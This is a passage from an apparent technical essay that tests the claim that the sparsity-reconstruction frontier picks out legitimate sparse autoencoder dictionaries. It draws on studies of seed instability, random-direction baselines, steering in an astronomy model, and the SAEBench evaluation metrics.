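The recovery figures at high L0 are also unreliable. In a rerun with settings that make training repeatable, the TopK SAE with 13 active latents recovered 18 of the 22 features, compared with an average of two or three before. The set-up should otherwise have been the same, so the last two pairs are weak evidence.

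A dictionary can have the right directions, and so score perfectly on this measure, without its latents showing when each feature is present. In the rerun, the SAE with four active latents recovered all 22 features, but for two of them the matching latent was never active when the feature appeared alone. The toy network had stored some features as pairs pointing in opposite directions, and the SAE had only one latent for each of the two pairs, which was active for one feature and inactive for the other.

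### Finding the right L0

If the correct dictionary loses mainly because L0 is wrong, the obvious fix is to find the right L0. *Sparse but Wrong* proposes a measure that doesn't require knowing the true features. It is the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of the $M$ decoder directions:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{M(M-1)} \sum_{i<j} |\cos(d_i, d_j)|$$

Latents that have all mixed in some of the same feature should point in more similar directions. If two otherwise perpendicular latents each contain an amount $\gamma$ of a third feature, their cosine similarity is $\gamma^2$ instead of zero. In the 50-feature model, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at an L0 of 11, which is the correct value.

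Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on two language models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, at many L0s. For Llama, $c_{\text{dec}}$ had a clear minimum. For layer 5 of Gemma, it was nearly flat over a long range, so the exact location of its minimum was not informative. In both models, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. They compared this with performance on more than 100 sparse probing tasks, which test how well a handful of latents can detect known properties of a text, and found that performance peaked at roughly the same L0.

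By one estimate, the right L0 for an SAE at layer 12 of Gemma is around 200 to 250. Most SAEs in Neuronpedia, a public library, have an L0 below 100. If the estimate is roughly right, many published comparisons use L0 values at which a correct dictionary would reconstruct less accurately than an incorrect one.

The starting L0 matters too. In the toy model, an SAE that started at an L0 of 20 and came down to 11 still learned the correct features. One that started at 2 and went up to 11 kept many wrong latents, so raising a low L0 during training isn't enough to correct them.

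Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say that $c_{\text{dec}}$ is better at ruling out an L0 that is clearly too low than at picking the best one. There may not be a single best L0, since at an L0 of 750 some latents in Gemma seemed to be active too often and others not often enough. The measure also assumes that true features are nearly perpendicular. If a network stores related features in similar directions, as it might for the days of the week, even a correct dictionary would have a higher $c_{\text{dec}}$. The match with sparse probing is reassuring, but it covers only properties that people have labeled.

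### Testing only at the right L0

A defender could accept all of this and apply the frontier test only at the right L0. This works well in the 50-feature model. At an L0 of 11, training for low error finds the correct dictionary, and a dictionary with the same L0 and noticeably higher error really is worse.

This version of the test loses the pluralism that made the proposal attractive, because it allows a single correct dictionary at one point on the curve instead of a family of perspectives. Dictionaries A, B and C have L0s of 20, 50 and 100, so if they have the same width, at most one of them can be right. Jones could defend a simpler rule by accepting more errors, but on this version a dictionary sparser than the correct one has the wrong L0.

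Some of the family might still be correct if width varies too, since narrower dictionaries have a lower correct L0. But in *Sparse but Wrong*, even the best available SAEs with 25 latents, at the correct L0 for that width, were partly wrong because they mixed in features that they had no latents for.

Restricting L0 doesn't deal with absorption either. The absorbing dictionary reconstructs just as well as the correct one and activates fewer latents. If both have to activate the same number, the absorbing dictionary has latents left over to represent something else. Finding the right L0 also requires $c_{\text{dec}}$ or sparse probing, neither of which is on the plot, so picking out the correct dictionary would depend mostly on a third criterion.

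A subtler defence would be that the hand-built SAE stops being correct once it is limited to five active latents, because it then leaves out about six of the features present in a typical input. On this view, it should lose because it misrepresents which features are present.

The objection about the encoder is fair, but leaving out a real feature is a smaller fault than including a false one. The five latents that do activate in the hand-built SAE are real features of the input, whereas the SAE that dominates it represents the input with mixtures that correspond to nothing in the model.

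### Denying that networks have true features

The other defense of the necessity claim is that toy models are misleading because real networks have no true features to get wrong. Leask and colleagues' failure to find canonical units gives this some support. Potts (2026), in the notes to a satirical song called *Methodological disaster zone*, adds that even zero error and a fixed level of sparsity don't uniquely determine an SAE's features, so it is unclear what the "true" ones would be.

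This reply is strongest for absorption. A commenter on the post *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* suggested that a different choice of features could have generated the same toy data. This is easy to verify for the parent and child, which occur in only three combinations: neither feature, the parent alone, and both together. An experimenter could have produced identical data from two features that never appear together, one along the parent's direction and one along the sum of the parent and child. Under that description, the absorbing dictionary is the correct one, and no test of the activations can determine which pair of features generated them.

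Evidence from outside the activations can still help show which dictionary is correct. When the Gemma model identified the first letter of "short", it used the same "starts with S" direction that a simple classifier finds across S words. That is a reason to think the network represents starting with S as one property, and that the dictionary with a gap at "short" fails to capture it.

The reply is much weaker for the 50-feature model. The true dictionary there reconstructs the data exactly with an average of 11 active latents. The dictionary that beats it at an L0 of 5 has a large reconstruction error, so it doesn't explain equally well how the data were generated.

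Denying that there are true features also changes the meaning of the necessity claim, which was that a dominated dictionary is a worse description of the network. If there is nothing for a description to get right, "worse" can only mean a higher L0 or a higher error, and the claim is true by definition. To give it more content, a defender has to name another standard for judging dictionaries, such as how well they support predictions or interventions, and show that dominated dictionaries do badly by that standard.

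## Is every dictionary on the frontier a genuine alternative?

The sufficiency claim covers every dictionary on the frontier, so a single dictionary there that is useless for understanding the network refutes the claim. The easiest counterexamples to find are at the ends of the curve.

### Lookup tables and rotated axes

The dictionary with one latent for every activation has an L0 of 1 and no error, but it is a lookup table and is useless for activations it hasn't stored. If width is unlimited, A, B and C drop off the frontier, leaving only the lookup table and dictionaries that average less than one active latent.

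At the other end of the frontier, the error is zero and there is no sparsity. Suppose activations can lie anywhere in a 512-dimensional space. A dictionary with two latents per dimension, one for positive values and one for negative, copies every activation exactly and uses 512 latents at a time. No dictionary of finite width can do the same with fewer active latents, because their directions would span only a lower-dimensional subspace, and a finite number of such subspaces can't fill the space. So this dictionary is on the frontier. Rotating its axes gives infinitely many others at the same point. One of them uses the individual neurons as its axes, although dictionaries were built because neurons have mixed responses.

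The cases at both ends of the curve show that the claim is false as stated, but a small amendment might save it. A defender can cap width and L0, and almost any sensible caps would exclude both ends. Dictionaries in the middle of the curve are a harder test of the claim.

### Changing only the seed

An SAE starts training from random weights set by a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK SAEs that differed only in the seed. Both had 32,768 latents and trained on activations from one component of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

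Latents have no fixed order, so the researchers first paired them using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the decoder directions and once on the encoder weights, and counted a latent as shared if both runs gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7. By this rule, the two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. Two SAEs with about 131,000 latents, trained on the larger Llama 3 8B, shared only 30%.

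Even with nine SAEs trained from different seeds, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight. Some of these latents are easy to interpret. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The latent it was paired with in another SAE has a similarity to it of about 0.1 and responds to fragments of words that are often not English. On average, though, latents that recur in more SAEs have better explanations.

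The overlap fell when the SAEs were wider or had more active latents, and rose with longer training. ReLU SAEs trained with an L1 penalty overlapped with each other more than TopK SAEs did, even at similar sparsity, although TopK usually has the better frontier.

Two SAEs that differ only in their random seed have the same L0 and probably almost the same error. If the defender applies dominance strictly, only one of them can be on the frontier, because a difference in the sixth decimal place of the error is enough to exclude the other. If the defender treats near-ties as ties, both are genuine perspectives, and so is every other dictionary that another seed would produce.

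### Perspectives or estimation error?

Two polls of the same electorate can give different results because of sampling error, and retrained dictionaries may differ for a similar reason. If so, a pluralist can't count the extra dictionaries as different perspectives on the network, just as we wouldn't count the two polls as different perspectives on the electorate.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove a theorem that helps to separate the possibilities. Two training runs, one of which sees only a fraction of the other's data, end up with the same latents as the data grows if four conditions hold:

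- Both runs have the same objective.
- Both samples represent the full range of activations well enough.
- Training gets close to the best possible solution.
- Only one dictionary is best, apart from the order of its latents.

If runs with the same objective keep disagreeing, there is too little data, training gets stuck, or several dictionaries are equally good. The first two are kinds of estimation error, and only the third allows for different perspectives. Disagreement caused by too little data should shrink as data is added. If training gets stuck, some runs should finish with a measurably higher loss than the best one. If several dictionaries are equally good, the disagreement should persist at equal loss, however much data is used and however carefully the dictionaries are trained.

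Some of the disagreement shrinks with more training data. Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs for Gemma-2-2B on different amounts of data and compared them with a reference SAE trained on 500 million activations. With 5 million activations, reconstruction was close to the reference SAE's, but only 2% of the latents strictly matched a latent in the reference. With 50 million, 29% did. Two dictionaries can therefore be close together on the plot while sharing almost no latents. Part of the difference between them is estimation error, which the plot doesn't show.

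Other evidence points to the third possibility. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the seed. For each latent in one SAE, they calculated what share of the other 95 contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The average was about 75%, higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, probably because the SAEs were narrower and the matching rule looser. Most latents recurred in nearly every SAE, a smaller group recurred in almost none, and few were in between.

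The unstable latents, which recurred in at most 5% of the other SAEs, matter less individually. They are active less than half as often as the stable ones, and many respond to surface details such as punctuation or fragments of words. Removing unstable latents damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones.

As a group, however, the unstable latents occupy much the same region of the space in every SAE. A classifier trained to recognise unstable directions in one SAE worked about as well on another. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that different runs often produce different axes for the same region. They found the same pattern in synthetic data, where SAEs recovered the region that some true features occupied but not the individual features.

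If that is right, many of these differences are like the difference between Fahrenheit and Celsius. The two grids contain the same information and can be converted into each other. No set of axes is the correct one, so the differences are not errors, but they hardly amount to different perspectives either. A claim about one unstable latent ("the network has a feature for this word fragment") would mostly be a claim about the seed.

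It also seems possible to remove much of the seed dependence with little extra training. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several SAEs, kept the ones that recurred most often, and trained the resulting dictionary briefly. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE.

### When is there only one answer?

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should treat agreement between training runs as an essential test of SAEs. They measure it by pairing the latents of two dictionaries and averaging the similarities:

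$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{M}\max_{\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{M} |\cos(d_i, d'_{\sigma(i)})|$$

Here $\sigma$ ranges over all one-to-one pairings, and a score of 1 means the dictionaries are the same apart from the order, length and sign of their directions. TopK SAEs trained on language-model activations scored about 0.80. An average can include many poor matches, so this score does not necessarily show closer agreement than the figures of 30% and 42% shared latents. For example, the score would be about 0.80 if 60% of the pairs had a similarity of 0.97 and the rest had 0.55.

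Song and colleagues also explain when runs should agree. Their main requirement is the spark condition, which says that no two different ways of activating at most $k$ latents produce the same reconstruction. If two dictionaries meet this condition and both reconstruct sufficiently varied data exactly with $k$ active latents, they must be the same apart from order and scaling. In a toy test with 16 features in 8 dimensions and three features present at a time, TopK dictionaries had an average similarity of 0.97 to the true dictionary, compared with 0.63 for standard SAEs.

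These conditions are hard to meet for a language model. The theorem guarantees agreement for a suitable set of $k\binom{M}{k}^2$ activations, which is more than $10^{219}$ for 32,768 latents with 32 active. Far fewer may be enough in practice. SAEs for language models also don't reconstruct activations exactly. Computing a dictionary's spark is NP-hard, as *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) points out, so checking the condition directly is impractical for a large dictionary. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* cites two newer proofs, from 2025 and 2026, that SAEs can recover the true features, but both rely on the features being very sparse.

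Even when two decompositions agree on the dictionary, they may disagree about which latents are active. Suppose a dictionary contains four directions in a plane, (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). The activation (1.4, 1.4) equals 1.4 times the first plus 1.4 times the second, and it also equals the third plus the fourth. Both descriptions use two latents and have no error, but they share no active latents. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that a perfectly stable dictionary can leave this kind of choice open on a nonzero share of inputs.

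They therefore call an SAE identifiable only if independent training runs on unlimited data give nearly the same dictionary and latent values. They show that this follows if reconstruction error is low, latents appear in varied enough combinations, and the latents used on any two inputs have nearly perpendicular directions.

They then tried to build such an SAE. One change let latents take negative values, so that a single latent could cover a direction and its opposite. Another penalised overlap between directions, and a third replaced the quick encoder with one that refines its choice in several steps. On Pythia-160M, with 4,096 latents and 40 active, the results were:

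| SAE | Squared error | Similarity of dictionaries | Overlap in active latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| Negative values allowed | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| Plus overlap penalty | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| Plus multi-step encoder | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

On real activations, the last SAE dominates the other three in sparsity and reconstruction, yet its runs agree least on both the dictionary and the choice of latents. TopK is the least consistent when the comparison uses the latents' values instead. Nelson and colleagues think the remaining problem is training, because the same design reconstructed one kind of synthetic data almost perfectly, with almost complete agreement between runs.

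Nelson and colleagues argue that if two SAEs uncover different mechanisms, they can't both be correct. A perspectivist would reject this as a general rule, since hydrodynamics and statistical mechanics can both be right about water. But physicists use those theories for different questions and know how to get from one to the other. SAEs trained with different random seeds are attempts to answer the same question, and it is hard to see how changing the seed could provide a different perspective.

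### SAEs with random parts

A dictionary on the frontier might also reflect very little of what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first looked for this problem in synthetic data with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, about 20 of them present at a time. They gave each SAE the correct width and L0. When some features were much more common than others, four SAE designs all explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%.

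These four SAEs are in the same place on the plot. A defender of the test can reply that none of them is on the ideal frontier, since the true dictionary with a good enough encoder would have no error, but on a real network nobody would know they fell short of it. Reconstruction was a better guide on another synthetic benchmark, SynthSAEBench, where the features are correlated. At an L0 of 20, the four designs ranked in the same order by variance explained as by feature recovery.

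For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues built baselines with random parts. One kept random decoder directions throughout training and learned only the encoder. Another let the directions move, but only as long as each kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. A third fixed the encoder's weights at random, so that training could adjust only the thresholds and the decoder. The results below are for BatchTopK SAEs on one layer of Gemma-2-2B, all with an L0 of 160:

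| SAE | Variance explained | Detecting a property with one latent | Editing a fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Directions near random | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Random directions | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The detection score is accuracy on properties such as sentiment, where guessing gives 0.5. The editing score measures whether a researcher can change one fact about an entity such as Paris without changing others. On a separate test of how well short descriptions predict a latent's activity, the SAE with nearly random directions scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained one.

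The paper slightly overstates its result when it says that its baselines match fully trained SAEs. No single baseline matches the trained SAE on everything, since the one that comes closest on detection is the worst at editing. A "near random" direction can also be partly learned, because one with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a learned component 0.6 times its length. But raising the minimum similarity to 0.95, which cuts that component to about 0.3, lowered the editing score only to 0.681.

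These baselines explained significantly less variance than fully trained SAEs in all 30 comparisons across two models and three layers. They are therefore dominated, and the frontier rightly excludes them, so they are not direct counterexamples to sufficiency. But they weaken the natural defense of A as a genuine perspective, which is that its latents are interpretable and useful for detecting and editing things. SAEs with largely random directions can do nearly as well on those tests, so passing them is weak evidence.

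### Dictionaries for untrained networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model instead of the SAE. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the ordinary models with untrained versions, and with versions whose weights they replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. As a control, they kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, which destroyed any consistent link between text and activations.

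Heap and colleagues had a language model describe each latent and then tested whether the description predicted which tokens activated it. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Reconstruction measures were also often similar for trained and random networks. In the smallest models, random networks scored lower than trained ones.

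A likely explanation is that text already has sparse structure. Each token is one of many thousands, and multiplying its vector by a random matrix changes the directions but keeps the sparse structure. In support of this, latents in random networks mostly responded to one token or a few, even in late layers, whereas latents in later layers of the trained network responded to a wider range of tokens. Heap and colleagues claim only that the usual average scores don't show whether SAEs have found what trained networks learn, not that SAEs miss it.

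A defender could accept that the best dictionaries for a random network are genuine perspectives on it, because the network does carry information about tokens. This is consistent, but it means a genuine dictionary need not describe anything the network has learned. A frontier dictionary for a trained network might also describe mostly the input text. Measuring error by the effect on the network's predictions would help, because a random network's predictions are terrible with or without an SAE, so there are no useful predictions for the dictionary to preserve.

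### Fifteen dictionaries for an astronomy model

If a dictionary's latents match something the network uses, changing them should change the network's output in a predictable way. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (Kendiukhov, 2026) tested this on AION-1, a model trained on images and measurements from astronomical surveys. One of its inputs is a map of where the survey's software detected an object. Moving this map by 25 pixels while keeping the image the same changes the model's estimate of a galaxy's brightness by a median of 79%.

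Kendiukhov tried to restore the estimate by adding a vector to the model's activations, a technique called steering. The simplest vector was the average activation with the correct map minus the average with the displaced one. It recovered 64.3% of the lost brightness, while a random vector of the same length recovered 13.4%. Kendiukhov then trained 15 BatchTopK SAEs with different widths, sparsity levels and seeds, and for each SAE built a vector from the latents that responded most to the correct map.

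The SAEs recovered between 26.0% and 74.7%, and 13 of the 15 did worse than the simple subtraction. Three SAEs with 2,048 latents and 32 active, trained from different seeds, had the same unexplained variance, 0.049, but recovered 62.8%, 63.9% and 45.5%.

Only three of the 15 are on the frontier, all with 8,192 latents:

| Active latents | Unexplained variance | Brightness recovered |
|---|---|---|
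| 16 | 0.052 | 37.4% |
| 32 | 0.031 | 34.2% |
| 64 | 0.023 | 53.5% |

The SAE that steered best had the highest error of all 15 and is dominated. Seed noise may not explain the whole pattern, because with 32 active latents, the three SAEs with the lowest errors recovered 26–34%, while the six with higher errors recovered at least 45%.

Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which activations vary most, did even worse on the plot. With 32 components, it left 0.242 of the variance unexplained but recovered 72.4% of the brightness.

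This result covers one behaviour in one layer of one model, and Kendiukhov chose latents by how much their activity changed rather than by their measured effect. Steering with the frontier SAEs might have worked well if the latents had been chosen better. But the SAEs' low error did not predict which ones would work with the selection method used.

### Requiring stability or causal effect

The defender's best repair is to count a dictionary on the frontier as genuine only if its latents also reappear when someone retrains it, or if changing them has the expected effect on the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a November review of the field, recommends checking both. For the causal check, removing a latent should remove its concept from the model's responses, activating it alone should produce the matching behaviour, and its effects shouldn't spread to other concepts. The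 review also advises researchers to present SAE features as "one valid approximate decomposition", which is close in spirit to the sufficiency claim.

A stability requirement would remove most of the seed problem while still allowing A, B and C, if each reappears at its own L0. But stability is not enough. The dictionary with no active latents is perfectly stable, and so is a set of random directions if every run uses the same set. Runs can also share a starting point by accident. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that all the Gemma Scope SAEs started from the same seed, so similarities between them may partly reflect that seed. Retraining can also repeat a systematic mistake, such as the mixed latents that lower the error when L0 is too low.

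A causal requirement should also include a baseline, because SAEs with nearly random directions edited facts as well as trained SAEs did, and a simple subtraction steered AION-1 better than most SAEs did. A dictionary that reappeared across seeds and clearly beat such baselines could reasonably count as a perspective.

With these requirements, however, the test no longer has only two axes. Measuring stability takes several training runs, and measuring causal effect takes experiments on the network, so neither can be calculated from a dictionary's L0 and error. Dictionaries on the frontier can also do poorly on the added requirements. Nelson and colleagues' lowest-error SAE had the least reproducible dictionary, and two of the three frontier SAEs in Kendiukhov's study steered worse than the median. A defender who insists on all the requirements may have few dictionaries left. A defender who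 lets stability or steering make up for higher error has to readmit some dominated dictionaries, and so also gives up the claim that a legitimate dictionary must be on the frontier.

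## What do the multi-metric evaluation suites measure, and do they rank dictionaries as the frontier does?

In 2024 and 2025, researchers built several tests that could supply criteria the frontier lacks. Some measure whether latents match known concepts, others whether a reader can understand them, and others whether changing them has the intended effect on the network. If the dictionaries with the best frontier scores also did best on these tests, it would hardly matter that the frontier has only two axes.

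### Tests from 2024

For board games, unlike ordinary text, we can list facts that the network ought to represent. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, used two small language models, one trained on transcripts of chess games and the other on transcripts of Othello games. The transcripts list only the moves, but earlier work had shown that a linear probe, a simple classifier, can recover the positions of the pieces from the network's activations. A fact such as "there is a knight on f3" is therefore about as close as we can get to a known feature in a trained network.

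The researchers trained more than 500 SAEs for each game and scored them in two ways. The first score, coverage, treats each latent as a detector for each fact. Its precision $P$ is how often the fact is true when the latent is active, and its recall $R$ is how often the latent is active when the fact is true. The F1 score combines them as $2PR/(P+R)$. Coverage is the best latent's F1 for each fact, averaged over all the facts. For example, a latent that is active only when there is a knight on f3, but in just 30% of those positions, has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.3 and an F1 of 0.46.

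The second score, board reconstruction, uses every latent with a precision of at least 95% for some fact. The rule is to predict a fact whenever any of its high-precision latents is active, and the score is the F1 of the predicted board against the real one. The best results were:

| Score | Linear probe | SAE on the trained network | SAE on an untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, chess | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.11 |
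| Coverage, Othello | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| Board reconstruction, chess | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| Board reconstruction, Othello | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.08 |

These scores separate trained networks from untrained ones much better than the description scores that Heap and colleagues examined. The gap between coverage and reconstruction probably arises because many latents detect a fact in only some of the positions where it holds, so several of them together recover the board although no single one matches the fact.

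The results partly support ranking dictionaries by the frontier. Both board-game scores were highest for SAEs near the bend in the curve, beyond which extra active latents add little accuracy. But SAEs with 8,192 latents had better board-game scores than those with 4,096, even though the two sizes did about equally well on L0 and loss recovered. Two dictionaries in the same place on the plot can therefore differ in how much of the board they capture.

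Gao and colleagues had no list of true features for GPT-2 and GPT-4, so they measured four other things. They measured the model's prediction loss when the reconstruction replaced the activation, and how well the best single latent detected each of 61 properties, such as sentiment, that they expected a good SAE to find. For explainability, they looked for short text patterns that predict when a latent is active, and checked precision as well as recall. An earlier scoring method gave too little weight to precision, so it had given a high score to the explanation "stop" for a latent that responded only to "don't stop" and "can't stop". Finally, they removed one latent at a time and measured how many of the possible next tokens this affected, on the theory that a natural feature should have a narrow effect.

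Wider SAEs generally did better on all four. With more active latents, the text patterns explained the latents less well, but removing a latent had a narrower effect and detection improved. These last two trends reversed when GPT-2 SAEs had 512 active latents for an activation with 768 numbers. So there was already evidence in 2024 that the best place on the curve depends on what a researcher wants.

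Makelov, Lange and Nanda took a third approach in 2024, comparing SAEs with a dictionary built by hand. They studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Previous research had worked out which facts the model uses to choose "Mary", so they could make a supervised dictionary of those facts and see how closely SAEs matched it. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues point out that this approach is hard to extend because it needs detailed knowledge of each task.

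### What SAEBench covers

SAEBench, which Karvonen, Rager and colleagues released in December 2024 and revised in March 2025, applies eight metrics to one large collection of SAEs with seven designs: ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Gated, p-annealing and Matryoshka. A p-annealing SAE starts training with an L1 penalty and gradually moves it closer to a count of active latents. A Matryoshka SAE learns several nested dictionaries of different sizes.

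The team trained each design with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents and targeted six L0s from 20 to 640. They did this for one middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and one of Pythia-160M, producing more than 200 SAEs. They trained every SAE on the same 500 million tokens in the same order, so differences in training data can't explain differences in scores.

### Reconstruction and explanation

Loss recovered is the metric closest to the frontier. Let $H_{\text{orig}}$ be the model's normal prediction loss, $H^*$ its loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation, and $H_0$ its loss when zeros replace the activation. Then

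$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}.$$

Suppose the normal loss is 3.0, the loss with zeros is 12.0 and the loss with the reconstruction is 3.2. The score is $(3.2 - 12.0)/(3.0 - 12.0)$, or about 0.98. A reconstruction that raised the loss to 3.9 would still score 0.90, even though the language model would be seriously worse.

High loss-recovered scores are easy to get because the baseline, replacing an activation with zeros, does so much damage. Gao and colleagues' SAE with 16 million latents recovered 98.2% of GPT-4's loss, but GPT-4's loss with the SAE inserted was what they would expect from a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

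Automated interpretability measures whether a short description predicts when a latent is active. A language model, GPT-4o mini, is given texts that activate the latent, with the active tokens marked, and writes a description. It then uses the description to pick out the activating texts from 14 new, unmarked ones: two that activate the latent most strongly, two that activate it to varying degrees and ten random texts. The score is the share of texts it classifies correctly, averaged over 1,000 latents. If it finds three of the four activating texts and wrongly picks one random text, it gets 12 out of 14 right, or 0.86. Answering "not active" every time would score 0.71 if none of the random texts activated the latent, so the useful range of scores is fairly narrow.

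### Finding a concept in one latent

For k-sparse probing, researchers begin with a property they can label, such as whether a product review is positive. They run the texts through the SAE and average each latent's value over the tokens of each text. They pick the $k$ latents whose averages differ most between positive and negative examples, train a simple classifier on those latents alone, and test it on new texts. (Chanin and colleagues select latents in another way, by training a classifier with an L1 penalty and keeping the latents with the largest weights.)

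SAEBench uses 35 such tasks, which cover professions, product categories, sentiment, human and programming languages, and news topics. The main results use $k = 1$, so a high score means a single latent tracks the property well. Scores for different SAEs fall in a narrow range, but all are well above the 0.65 that Karvonen, Rager and colleagues got from single entries of Gemma's activation vectors.

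The absorption metric looks for gaps of the kind that appeared at the word "short". For each letter of the alphabet, a linear probe learns a direction $p$ in the activations that indicates words starting with that letter. Sparse probing then identifies the main latent for the letter. Further latents count as main latents if each raises the classifier's F1 by more than 0.03. On any word that the probe classifies correctly, latent $i$ contributes $a_i\, d_i \cdot p$ to the direction, where $a_i$ is its value and $d_i$ its unit-length decoder direction. If the main latents contribute less than the activation itself contains, the word's absorption score is

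$$\frac{\text{contribution of other latents}}{\text{contribution of other latents} + \text{contribution of main latents}}.$$

The "other latents" include only those with a positive contribution. Suppose that, in the activation for "short", the main latent supplies 2 units of the S direction and the "short" latent supplies 6. The score is then 6/(2 + 6), or 0.75. The SAE's overall score is the average over all correctly classified words. SAEBench plots one minus this average so that higher is better.

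Chanin and colleagues originally counted absorption only when removing the absorbing latent changed the model's spelling answer. That test fails in later layers because the model has already copied the first letter to the position where it answers. The SAEBench version works at every layer but doesn't show that the model uses the absorbed information.

### Changing one thing at a time

The other four metrics involve interventions, in which a researcher changes some latents and checks whether only the intended thing changes.

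RAVEL tests whether a researcher can edit one fact about an entity without changing the others. For example, to make the model treat Paris as a city in Japan where people still speak French, the researcher copies the values of some latents from "Tokyo" to "Paris". An optimisation procedure uses 7,000 training examples to select which latents to copy. The cause score is how often the intended fact changes, the isolation score is how often the other facts stay the same, and the RAVEL score is their average. A method that learns its own directions for the task, without an SAE, scores 0.87.

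The unlearning metric measures whether a researcher can remove the model's knowledge of one subject. The procedure finds latents that activate often on text about that subject but rarely on ordinary text, then sets them to negative values whenever they activate. The score comes from the setting with the lowest accuracy on the target subject, among those that keep at least 99% accuracy on unrelated subjects. The metric relies on only one of the available tests because Gemma-2-2B had too little knowledge for the others.

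Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a deliberately biased classifier. Its training data contain only male professors and female nurses, so it learns to use gender as well as profession. The researcher sets to zero the latents that contribute most to a separate gender classifier, usually 20 of them, and tests the biased classifier on data with all four combinations. With $A_{\text{base}}$ for its accuracy before the change, $A_{\text{abl}}$ for its accuracy afterwards and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ for the accuracy of a classifier trained on unbiased data, the score is

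$$S_{\text{SCR}} = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}.$$

If accuracy rises from 0.60 to 0.74 and the unbiased classifier reaches 0.95, the score is 0.14/0.35, or 0.40. This means that using the SAE recovered 40% of the accuracy lost to the bias.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) extends the idea to several classes, such as five professions. The researcher trains a classifier for each class and finds the latents most important to it. Let $A_j$ be the normal accuracy of classifier $j$, and $A_{i,j}$ its accuracy after the researcher sets the latents for class $i$ to zero. The score is the average damage to the intended class minus the average damage to the others:

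$$S_{\text{TPP}} = \operatorname{mean}_{i=j}(A_j - A_{i,j}) - \operatorname{mean}_{i\neq j}(A_j - A_{i,j}).$$

(Karvonen, Rager and colleagues print the subtractions in the opposite order, which would make good scores negative.) If removing the dentist latents cuts the dentist classifier's accuracy by 0.30 and the other classifiers' by 0.02, and the other professions show the same drops, the score is 0.28.

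SCR and TPP are stricter than RAVEL and unlearning in one respect, because they set latents to zero, which removes a concept completely only if the researcher has found all the latents that carry it. Pushing a few latents hard can change a model's behaviour even when the concept is spread over many others.

The team also tried several of the metrics on SAEs for an untrained version of Pythia-1B. SAEs for the trained model did much better on sparse probing and SCR, but only slightly better on automated interpretability. They did worse on TPP, though that comparison may mean little, because the classifiers for the untrained model were less accurate to begin with.

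An SAE that scores well against other SAEs may still be worse than a simpler method. On AxBench, a 2025 benchmark for detecting concepts and steering models, methods such as prompting and comparing average activations beat SAEs. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that classifiers built on SAE latents had no consistent advantage over classifiers built directly on activations.

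### Where the rankings agree and disagree

For SAEs with 65,000 latents on Gemma and an L0 below 100, the architectures rank clearly on loss recovered, from best to worst: BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, p-annealing and ReLU. At L0s from 100 to 500, most of the differences are small, but p-annealing and ReLU still trail.

Matryoshka is a mediocre design by the frontier's measure, but Karvonen, Rager and colleagues found that it did best on five of the eight metrics at L0s from 40 to 200: absorption, RAVEL, SCR, TPP and sparse probing. The project's web page describes it as only "near best" on sparse probing. Its lead on absorption and SCR was large, at 30–40%.

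Above an L0 of 200, Matryoshka was often no better than the other designs. Its advantage was also smaller in narrower dictionaries and absent on SCR in Pythia-160M. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues suspect that such a small model represents concepts like professions too weakly for the test to work.

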